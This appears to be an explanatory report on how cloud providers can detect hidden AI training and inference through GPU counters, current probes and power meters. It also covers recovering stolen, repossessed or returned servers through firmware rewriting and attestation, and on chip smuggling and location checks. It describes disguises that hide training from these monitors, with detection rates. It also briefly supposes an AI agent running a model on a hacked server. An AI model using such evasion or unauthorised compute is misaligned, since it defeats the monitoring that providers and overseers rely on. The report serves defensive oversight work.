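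Another way to avoid the counters is to give the GPU a test and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry* describes several versions. In one, a verifier sends the GPU a puzzle that it can only solve by trial and error. On an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU, the puzzles took longer to solve while a language model was running, and a large model delayed them more than a small one.

In another version, the verifier stores a block of random data in the GPU's memory and later asks, without warning, for a calculation that needs it. If someone has moved the data out to make room for another job, the answer arrives late. Both versions can indicate that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but they don't identify the work. The researchers call the results indicators of use, not proof.

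### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in electric current, around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, so their measurements did not rely on the host's software. They sampled the probe's output ten million times a second in five-second recordings.

The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. These covered 17 open-weight language models, each in inference and three kinds of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle GPU. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

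Another 680 recordings contained disguised training, which brought the total to 1,610. The researchers tested four disguises, again leaving each out of the classifier's training data in turn. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for each of three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip left by a weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

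Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms in their ordinary recordings. When they chose the threshold using only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, false alarms increased. A provider would need to test the rule on its own customers' work before relying on it.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which the researchers report the slowdown. A run that would normally take ten days would therefore take about 14 to 32 days. This could discourage a customer who pays by the hour, but a thief using someone else's account doesn't pay for the extra time.

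The classifier was still almost 95 per cent accurate with about 38,000 samples a second instead of ten million. If each sample takes two bytes, the lower rate reduces the data from about 1.7 TB to 6.6 GB per GPU per day. A provider could also save storage by recording for a few seconds at random times.

The results come from one GPU, so the classifier might need new examples for other hardware. The models had between 4 billion and 21 billion weights, and each training recording included at least one complete weight update. Larger models can take longer than five seconds per step, so a short recording might miss the most revealing phase. The inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts and did not include writing an answer word by word, which is a large part of what a chatbot does.

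Someone has to install the probe and protect it from tampering. This would be difficult for a regulator who needs access to another country's data centres, but easier for a cloud company, which already owns the building. The company's main difficulties would be privacy and the cost of a probe for each GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text. A provider that recorded signals this detailed would have to protect them as carefully as its customers' data.

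### Detection from a data centre's power supply

A single power meter at the entrance to a data centre would be cheaper than a probe on every GPU. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a method for detecting the rhythm of a large training run in the meter's readings, which they tested on simulated data. In the simulation, one large job accounts for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power and several small training jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the large job as either inference, as the operator declared, or hidden training.

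The rhythm of a real run is hard to follow because it changes. One slow or overheated GPU delays all the others, so a test that looks for a fixed rhythm can lose track of it. The researchers adapted a method from sonar, called Viterbi tracking:

1. The meter records power for five minutes, in most of the tests at 20 readings a second.
2. The software divides the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
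3. It searches for a strong fluctuation that continues from one piece to the next. The frequency may change, but each change lowers the score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in 99 per cent of simulated recordings in which the large job is inference. This sets the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent per recording.

When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected training in at least 96 per cent of the recordings that contained it, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test that assumed a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady, but only 59 per cent when it drifted slightly.

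The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A billing meter that records once a minute would therefore be too slow.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Seven had little effect on the tracker, which still detected at least three quarters of the recordings at every setting. The eighth, in its strongest form, hid training in 73 per cent of recordings. In a small experiment with this method, a model with 30 million weights needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality. The increase might be different for a model thousands of times larger.

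Training runs usually last much longer than five minutes, so the verifier has many chances to detect them. But false alarms accumulate too. A day has 288 five-minute windows, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in each would give about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combine the windows into one test. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated ones without the hidden run and calculate p, roughly the share of them that score at least as high. They then convert p into a factor:

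- e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 gives a factor of about 35. Two such windows in a row would raise an alarm, because 35 × 35 = 1,225.

Against the strongest hiding method, this test caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, a rate of 0.15 per cent against a target of 0.1 per cent. In the earlier example, half the flags were right at about this rate. But this test covers a whole data centre, so it can't identify one job among 10,000.

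The tracker can also mistake other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and the oscillation of a GPU's own power controller. Three classifiers that used several features of the power signal each labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of every load as training. A better classifier wouldn't help if two programs draw power in the same way, because the meter measures only power.

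These figures come from a data centre model whose inference part has not been checked against real measurements. The simulation also leaves out energy storage that completely smooths the power supply. Some operators may install such storage for ordinary engineering reasons, and a meter outside it would record no rhythm. The researchers suggest placing another meter between the storage and the GPUs.

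The three experiments used different units, so their rates are not directly comparable:

| | GPU counters | Current probe | Data-centre meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 1,610 recordings on one H200 | Simulated power |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million; about 38,000 nearly as good | 20; at least 2 needed |
| Result for ordinary work | 98.9% of training windows detected | 97% of recordings classified correctly | At least 96% of training windows detected |
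| False alarms | 3.06% of 30-second windows | About 3% errors of all kinds | 1% of five-minute windows; 0.15% of days |
| Detection of the hardest disguise | 43% of windows | 48–88% of recordings; at least 98% with the extra rule | 27% of windows; 87% of day-long runs |
| Who could falsify the readings | Anyone who controls the host's software | Someone who tampers with the probe | Someone who tampers with the meter |

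### What a public provider gains

GPU counters are the most practical of the three for a provider that controls the host. Reading them adds almost no overhead and lets the provider identify the server concerned. A current probe would be more useful on bare-metal machines, where the provider can't trust the tenant's software but still owns the power cables.

Metering a data centre's total power suits a site with one dominant customer. On a public cloud, a thief's eight-GPU server might use less than 0.02 per cent of the power in a 35-megawatt data centre, compared with 90 per cent for the large job in the simulation.

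Recognising training helps with a few rules that depend on the kind of work being run. A provider could enforce a ban on training in free accounts, or identify the parts of a large run that a customer has split to stay below a reporting threshold.

However, most providers sell GPUs for training, so an alarm for every training job would mostly flag normal business. It also would not show whether the account's owner or a thief had started the job.

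Inference is a bigger gap. If an intruder or an AI agent ran a trained model on a hacked server, even a perfect training detector would not flag it, because no training would be taking place. The power draw might look like that of a customer's chatbot, because the GPU performs the same kind of forward pass whatever the output is used for.

Finer measurements could reveal more about which kind of model is running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a method called WAVE identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy from 24 detailed performance counters. But reading these counters adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes, and no provider could do this continuously to paying customers' jobs.

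The classifiers are more promising against cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari's design first separates AI work from everything else, and their examples include 36 mining runs. This could reveal mining on a GPU that its owner rents out only for AI, but only if there is a record of what the GPU is supposed to be doing.

### What comparison with declared use adds

Scher and Thiergart proposed such a record for international agreements and called it compute accounting. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check it partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The data centre would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify work by power draw alone if a government was trying to hide the work.

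A public provider could use a simpler version. The tenant would declare the kind of work, the number of GPUs and the usual hours, without revealing any code or data. The provider would compare this with its readings:

| Declared use | What the readings suggest | What the provider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No job | The GPU is busy | Someone is using it without a declared job |
| Inference | Training | The tenant's plans have changed, or someone else is using the account |
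| AI training | Mining or other non-AI work | The work does not fit the declaration |
| Training | Training | Nothing unusual, even if a thief is responsible |
| Inference | Inference | Nothing unusual, unless the amount or the hours differ |

A busy GPU with no declared job is the easiest case to detect and needs no classifier. In measurements from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), an A100 drew about 63 to 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts in training. Checking power draw could therefore expose a thief who uses a GPU that the victim has reserved but left idle.

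Declarations also reduce the number of useless alarms when training is allowed. Take the same 10,000 jobs, but suppose that 2,000 are permitted and declared training runs, ten are undeclared ones and 7,990 are other work. With the rates from the telemetry experiment, the classifier would flag:

- permitted training: 2,000 × 0.989 = 1,978
- undeclared training: about 10
- other work: 7,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 244

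Without declarations, the provider would have 2,232 flags to check, of which about 0.4 per cent would concern undeclared training. If it excluded jobs that had declared training, it would have 254 flags to check, of which about 4 per cent would concern undeclared training.

Comparing the amount of work is harder than comparing its type. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy one A100 used per operation and found a 25-fold difference between the lowest and highest cases. Most of the difference came from the format in which the GPU stores numbers. The same amount of electricity can therefore represent very different numbers of operations.

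Even if the verifier knows that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, each operation can cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A hidden operation may cost as little as 0.51. Uncertainty about the GPU's idle power leaves room for further hidden work equal to about 26 per cent of its capacity. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the capacity, and the hidden work that a power meter cannot rule out is:

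- (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 × 0.42 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

A cheat could hide at most 116 per cent of the computation that the GPU could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the GPU performs some simpler operations twice as fast. This limit assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. A schedule that the researchers constructed could hide at least 41 per cent.

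The limit falls to 5.9 per cent if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, measure the energy it needs, and impose further restrictions. If this single-GPU result also applied to an eight-GPU server, the server could still run hidden work equal to about half a GPU's capacity. The check would require the tenant's code and data, which many commercial customers would refuse to hand over. A research centre might find it easier to ask for these, since it has already approved the project and can rerun a small part of a suspicious job with the scientist's help.

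An intruder who can edit the declaration can make it match their own work. The provider should ask someone other than the account's current user, such as the lead scientist or the person who pays the bill, to confirm any change.

If a thief runs a model in an account whose declared use is inference, the best remaining evidence is the amount of work the GPUs do. The customer knows how many requests its service answered, and the provider knows how much electricity the GPUs used. If electricity use doubles while the number of requests stays the same, they have reason to look for a second model. A thief who adds only 5 per cent to electricity use would be much harder to notice, because longer questions from honest users could have the same effect.

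## Stolen, repossessed and returned servers

A provider can lose control of a server when a thief steals it, a lender repossesses it over an unpaid loan, or a tenant rents it as bare metal and later returns it. In each case, someone else has controlled the compute core, meaning the GPU board or the whole server. Whoever receives it next needs to know what was on it when it left, such as data and keys, and whether anything was hidden in it while it was away.

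Customers routinely return rented servers, and according to Eclypsium, a firmware security company, a bare-metal server could easily pass through dozens of customers. GPU cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions of dollars against their chips, so repossession could leave a lender owning servers it has never operated.

### What leaves with a server and what may come back

A server's disks may hold model weights, customers' files and logs, but a thief can do more damage with the keys stored beside them, because cloud and SSH keys can be used from any other computer. Many servers also hold a certificate that lets them join their cluster automatically. Unless someone revokes it, the cluster may accept the stolen machine, or another machine with a copy of the certificate, as a member.

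| Part | What may leave with it | What may come back hidden in it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | Weights, customer data, logs, saved keys | Malware, altered system files | Erase or replace the disks |
| Management controller | Passwords, records of past activity | Altered firmware, extra accounts | Rewrite the firmware and change the passwords |
| Motherboard, network cards and drive electronics | Settings | Altered firmware | Rewrite the firmware or replace the part |
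| GPU memory | Remains of recent work, while the power is on | Nothing after a full power-off | Cut the power |
| Keys and certificates | Access to the cluster and other services | Nothing, but another machine may use a copy | Revoke them |

Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen server if the key is kept elsewhere, for example on another server that releases it only inside the provider's building. It protects less if the machine unlocks its own disks at start-up with a key stored on the motherboard, because the thief has both the disks and the key.

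The usual American reference for erasing disks is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes three levels of erasure. Clearing uses ordinary commands and prevents simple recovery. Purging is meant to prevent recovery even with laboratory methods, and destruction also makes the disk unusable.

Clearing may leave data on the flash drives in GPU servers, because an ordinary overwrite can miss the drives' spare areas. A provider can instead use the drive's own purge command or, if the drive has always encrypted its contents, destroy the encryption key. But erasing the drives does not change the firmware in the server's other chips.

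### Eclypsium's Cloudborne test

Eclypsium showed in 2018 that a change to firmware could survive a server's return to a major cloud. It rented a server from SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM had bought in 2013, and targeted its baseboard management controller. Eclypsium later named the weakness Cloudborne. The test had these steps:

1. The researchers chose a data centre that seemed to have few servers of one type, which improved their chance of getting the same machine twice. They rented one and recorded its serial numbers.
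2. They confirmed that the controller had the manufacturer's latest firmware.
3. They replaced the firmware with a copy in which they had changed a single bit, inside a comment in a text file. The change had no effect on how the controller worked.
4. They added an administrator account to the controller and returned the server to IBM.
5. They rented more servers until they received one with the same serial number.

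IBM's return process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. The controller also kept its root password and old logs, so a former customer could still have had a working password, and a new customer could have read about the previous customer's activity.

The change required no hacking skill. Software on the server can send commands to the controller over internal connections that require no password. The main remaining barrier is a digital signature check on new firmware, which Eclypsium warned that some controllers don't perform.

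IBM responded in a public notice on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium published its research. IBM (2019) accepted that an attacker could overwrite the firmware, return the server and then attack its next user, but argued that the controller's limited memory and processing power made this difficult. It also said that it had found no sign of such an attack and that each customer's controllers were on a separate private network. IBM rated the flaw as low severity, according to Barth's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*.

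Eclypsium rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The controller manages the server, so it can read the server's files and memory, reinstall its software and send data to an outside network. Eclypsium's rating is more convincing for ordinary data theft, which needs little computing power, than for unauthorised AI workloads.

IBM's point about memory is stronger when the worry is a hidden AI model. Firmware files for one recent controller can be no larger than 64 MB. A trillion-weight model takes up about 1,000 GB:

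- 1,000 GB ÷ 64 MB ≈ 15,600

Even a model with one billion weights would be about 16 times too large to fit in firmware. But firmware could hide a small program that lets an intruder back in to install a model on the server's disks.

To fix the flaw, IBM began reinstalling factory firmware on every controller before giving the server to another customer. This included controllers that already reported the latest version, which matters because altered firmware can report a false version. IBM also began erasing the controller's logs and creating new passwords.

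Eclypsium first warned IBM on 6 September 2018 and had seen no change by 16 February 2019. Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February, after IBM had announced the fix, so the fix may not have reached every server at once.

Eclypsium followed only one server, from a manufacturer whose hardware it already knew to be vulnerable. It believed that many other providers had the same weakness, but the test does not show how many.

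NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), published in 2018, cover this kind of attack. They recommend that manufacturers build systems that protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any changes that get through, and restore a trusted copy. IBM's rewriting of firmware is a form of recovery that works even if nobody has detected a change.

### Supermicro's firmware flaws of 2025

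Protection is difficult to get right, as a series of flaws in controllers from the server manufacturer Supermicro showed. These controllers check a signature before installing firmware. In January 2025, Supermicro repaired a flaw in this check that could let an attacker install malicious firmware. In September, Ivanov (2025), of the firmware security company Binarly, reported that his team had found a way around the repair and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products.

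The flaw in the other products also defeated the controller's root of trust, a hardware feature meant to stop altered firmware from starting. A provider that relied on this feature could have wrongly concluded that a returned server was clean.

Supermicro rated both flaws 7.2 out of 10, below the critical range, partly because an attacker first needs administrator rights. That requirement is less reassuring for a returned server, because some bare-metal tenants have had those rights. IBM, for example, gave its bare-metal customers access to the controllers.

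Supermicro repaired the two flaws, and Binarly again bypassed the repairs. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes a final set of patches released in January 2026, a year after the first repair. In his tests on two motherboards, the patches blocked the known attacks and stopped anyone from reinstalling older, vulnerable firmware. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists more than 100 affected products, mostly motherboards from its X11 to X14 lines. The repaired firmware version varies by board, such as 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaws.

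Ivanov was still concerned that Supermicro had not replaced the keys it uses to sign firmware, and that on the X13SEM-F the new checks run inside the controller's ordinary operating system, where an intruder who already has full control could bypass them. A compromised controller might also report a successful update while keeping the old firmware. For a server that has been in unknown hands, it is therefore safer to rewrite the controller's memory chip directly with a separate device.

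In June 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC management-controller software, which lets an attacker bypass the login, to its list of flaws with evidence of active exploitation (CISA, 2025). According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw on the list, and attackers could exploit it remotely. Neither source links the flaw to returned servers.

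### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU has a small amount of fast local memory that programs use for temporary data. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits reported that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so one user's program could read what another's had left behind. Its report, *LeftoverLocals*, describes tests on 11 devices from seven manufacturers.

The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, their program could read about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a calculation. A model with 7 billion weights needed roughly 33 such calculations for a query:

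- 5.5 MB × 33 ≈ 181 MB

The researchers identified which public model the victim was using. They then captured the small set of numbers entering the model's last layer and used the public weights to calculate the words. The recovered text had some missing, repeated or wrong words, but was still easy to understand. The attack worked between containers and needed no administrator rights.

| Manufacturer | Affected products | Fix |
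|---|---|---|
| AMD | Many Radeon cards, and data-centre GPUs including the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X | An optional protective mode, available from May 2024 for the first products |
| Apple | Some devices, including the M2 MacBook Air | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; some older devices also appeared to have a patch |
| Qualcomm | Some phone and tablet GPUs | Firmware updates for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs | Software release 23.3, December 2023 |
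| NVIDIA and Arm | None, according to the companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found in the test | None needed |

SC Media reported in January 2024 that Qualcomm's first updates had fixed the Adreno 630 family, but that some other models might still be vulnerable.

AMD's fix matters most to cloud providers. Its protective mode makes the GPU run programs one at a time and clear its registers, which hold temporary data, between them. This slows down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists updates for different products as late as 2025 and states that the mode is off by default, so a provider that installs the new driver without switching the mode on remains exposed.

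The flaw affects GPUs that several users share, or that pass to a new user without losing power. GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs a server and takes it should find nothing useful in that memory, but the weights and data on the server's disks remain.

### How attestation works

Attestation gives the next operator a way to check some of a server's firmware from a distance. The details vary between manufacturers, but the process usually has these steps:

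1. **Built-in key.** The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key is meant never to leave the chip.
2. **Measured start-up.** Before each piece of start-up software runs, the piece before it calculates its hash. The chip adds the hash to a running record that software cannot rewrite.
3. **Fresh challenge.** The person checking the machine, called the verifier, sends it a new random number.
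4. **Signed report.** The chip signs the record together with the random number. An intruder can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the record with known-good values from the manufacturer or from an earlier check.
6. **Revocation.** The verifier makes sure that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the certificate, for instance because someone has extracted the key. He also rejects firmware versions with known flaws.

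The running record works by combining each new measurement with everything before it:

- new record = hash(old record, new measurement)

If an intruder changes one piece of start-up software, its hash changes and so does every later value of the record. The intruder can't undo this, because he can only add measurements to the record. Even the one-bit change made in the Cloudborne test would have altered the hash of the controller's firmware.

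That would have helped only if the report covered the controller. A report from the main processor may describe the motherboard's firmware and the operating system but leave out the controller, network cards and drives. The verifier therefore needs a list of every part that contains firmware, and a separate way to check any that can't sign a report.

### What attestation cannot prove

A valid attestation report does not show where a server is or who owns it. The chip signs the same measurements in Texas as in Shenzhen. A stolen server can pass verification as easily as it did before the theft, unless the owner has reported it missing and the verifier checks the serial number or key.

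The report also contains little evidence of later behaviour, because most measurements happen at start-up. An intruder who exploits a flaw an hour later may leave them unchanged, and could also install an AI model as an ordinary data file, which the measurements normally don't include.

Attestation is even less reliable when an attacker has physical possession of the server. In 2025, several academic teams showed that such an attacker could defeat protections designed mainly against remote attacks. In one attack, TEE.fail, researchers connected inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from the encrypted traffic. On some machines, these included keys used to sign attestation reports.

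A thief with such a key can sign a report that describes approved software while the machine runs something else. This is more serious than forged telemetry, because the verifier normally relies on the signature to rule out forgery. The manufacturer can revoke the key once it learns of the theft, but the thief has good reason to hide the theft. A dishonest marketplace host has the same opportunity, because he has the machine from the start.

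Better physical protection would make this harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed security processor whose enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. O'Gara and colleagues also consider strong tamper protection essential, but treat its design as an open research problem. Until such protection is common, a good report from a server in a guarded building should be trusted more than the same report from one that has spent two months in an unknown warehouse.

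### How to recover a repossessed server

Suppose a lender repossesses an eight-GPU server from a bankrupt rental firm. Nobody knows who had access to it during the previous 60 days, and the lender wants to sell it to a cloud provider. A careful recovery would go as follows:

1. **Isolate the server.** Staff disconnect every network cable, including the management controller's. If the server is off, they leave it off. If it is running, a specialist copies its memory before cutting the power, because memory may contain the only trace of a running program.
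2. **Record the serial numbers.** Staff photograph the server and list the chassis, motherboard, GPUs, network cards and drives. They compare the labels with the purchase records and later with the numbers that the parts report electronically. A mismatch may mean that someone has swapped a part.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff remove the drives and copy them through a write blocker, a device that prevents any change to the original. They also copy the firmware chips and the controller's logs, calculate a hash of each copy, and record who made it and when.
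4. **Revoke credentials.** The rental firm or its administrator cancels every key, password and certificate that the server held. This should begin as soon as the server goes missing, because it does not require the machine. Staff also look for credentials in the copies that nobody had listed.
5. **Compare and rewrite the firmware.** Staff compare the copies with the manufacturer's official files, then rewrite all the firmware, including parts that match. They use a separate device for the management controller and erase or replace the drives.
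6. **Attest.** A verifier on another machine asks the processor and each GPU for a signed report and checks it against known-good values.
7. **Test in quarantine.** The server runs ordinary jobs on a closed network. A switch outside the server records every connection it attempts, and a meter shows whether it uses more power than expected when idle.
8. **Readmit or scrap.** If the checks agree, the provider gives the server a new network identity and treats it as a new machine. If they don't, it replaces the doubtful parts or scraps the server.

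Copying the evidence takes hours, not weeks. If the server has eight drives of 3.84 TB each and staff can copy 2 GB a second in total, they need:

- 8 × 3,840 GB = 30,720 GB
- 30,720 ÷ 2 = 15,360 seconds, or about 4.3 hours

Investigators have to examine a suspicious server before anyone cleans it, because cleaning destroys evidence. Rewriting the firmware removes a hidden program but may also destroy the only copy of it. Without that copy, investigators cannot search the firm's other servers for the same program or learn which outside address it contacted. IBM erases the controller's logs, which protects the previous customer's privacy, but on a suspicious server this would also remove a record of what happened.

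The copies also create a privacy problem, because the rental firm's customers may have left medical records or private models on the disks. Owning the server does not necessarily give a lender the right to read this data. Staff can encrypt the copies and let an investigator open only what the case requires.

The quarantine test can miss a patient program. Suppose hidden firmware contacts its owner once every 30 days, at a time unrelated to the test. The chance that a seven-day test would record the contact is:

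- 7 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent

A week without suspicious activity is weak evidence that a server is clean, because a hidden program may not have acted yet. Rewriting the firmware is more effective because it can remove such a program while it is still inactive.

### When a gap in custody justifies new parts

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a device, when, and what they did to it. It matters because software checks are poor at finding physical changes. Someone left alone with a server for a few hours could swap its network card for an altered one, add a small device to the motherboard, or try to extract a signing key.

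A gap in custody records does not always justify new parts. If a courier's record is missing for two hours but the tamper-evident seals are intact, staff can probably recover the server without replacing anything. After sixty days in an unknown warehouse, especially if the seals are broken or a serial number doesn't match, they should replace the parts that are difficult to check and cheap compared with the GPUs, such as the drives, network cards and management controller. On many servers the controller is part of the motherboard, so staff have to replace both.

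The decision also depends on the server's next job. Suppose the new parts cost $25,000 and a hidden program would cause $2 million of damage on a cluster that holds valuable models. Replacement would be worthwhile if it removed more than this much risk:

- $25,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 1.25 per cent

The figure would be 50 per cent on an isolated machine for student exercises, where the same program might cause only $50,000 of damage. Nobody has good data on how often recovered servers contain hidden programs, so staff have to estimate these risks from the custody record and the condition of the machine.

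The GPUs are the hardest part of the decision because they hold most of the server's value. If their serial numbers match, their firmware can be cleanly rewritten and their reports are valid, a provider might reasonably keep them for ordinary work. It should be more reluctant to use them for confidential computing, because a stolen signing key would still work after every other part had been replaced.

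### Smuggled chips

AI chips can also reach unapproved users through smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing a congressional committee, reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An earlier indictment, from November 2025, concerned chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

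The trade may be much larger than these two cases. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. In May 2026 the Senate passed his bill, which would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. It still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

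The allegations are about where the chips went, and neither account describes investigators finding rogue AI software on a recovered server. Smugglers usually want working hardware to sell, so they have no obvious reason to hide software on it. But a chip that has passed through several front companies has a poor custody record, so a provider that later receives it should check it as carefully as the repossessed server.

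### Checking a chip's location

Location checks could help expose both theft and smuggling. Scher and Thiergart describe two main methods. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, several servers around the world can send signals to a chip and measure how long each answer takes.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the delay includes both the challenge and the reply, so the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending the challenge, the chip is at most 400 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

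A slow network or a deliberate delay can make a chip seem further away, but not closer. A late answer therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as its signing key is still secret. If a smuggler extracts the key, an accomplice in Singapore can answer for the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that honest owners could use location checks to show cheaply that they still have their chips. A provider could also use the checks to detect theft. However, a chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so the provider would need to send someone to find out whether an unresponsive chip had been stolen or was just broken.

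A location check also does not detect what a chip is being used for. If a thief used a stolen password to run a model on a server in its proper data centre, the server would pass every location check.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would require location checks on some exported AI chips and require manufacturers to report credible information that their chips had gone to forbidden users. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026.

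The version of the Chip Security Act passed in March did not require electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes periodic inspections as well as mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, reads it as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four options, any one of which would be enough. She objects that operators could move smuggled chips before a periodic inspection. Random visits or very short notice would make that harder.

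The Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not oblige an American provider to track a server inside the United States. Such a provider might still benefit if manufacturers built the same feature into every chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not answer the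 magazine's request to confirm his account.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Her sources said that negotiators had made few changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. If the one-year limit survives and the law takes effect at the end of 2026, the location requirement would have to begin by the end of 2027.
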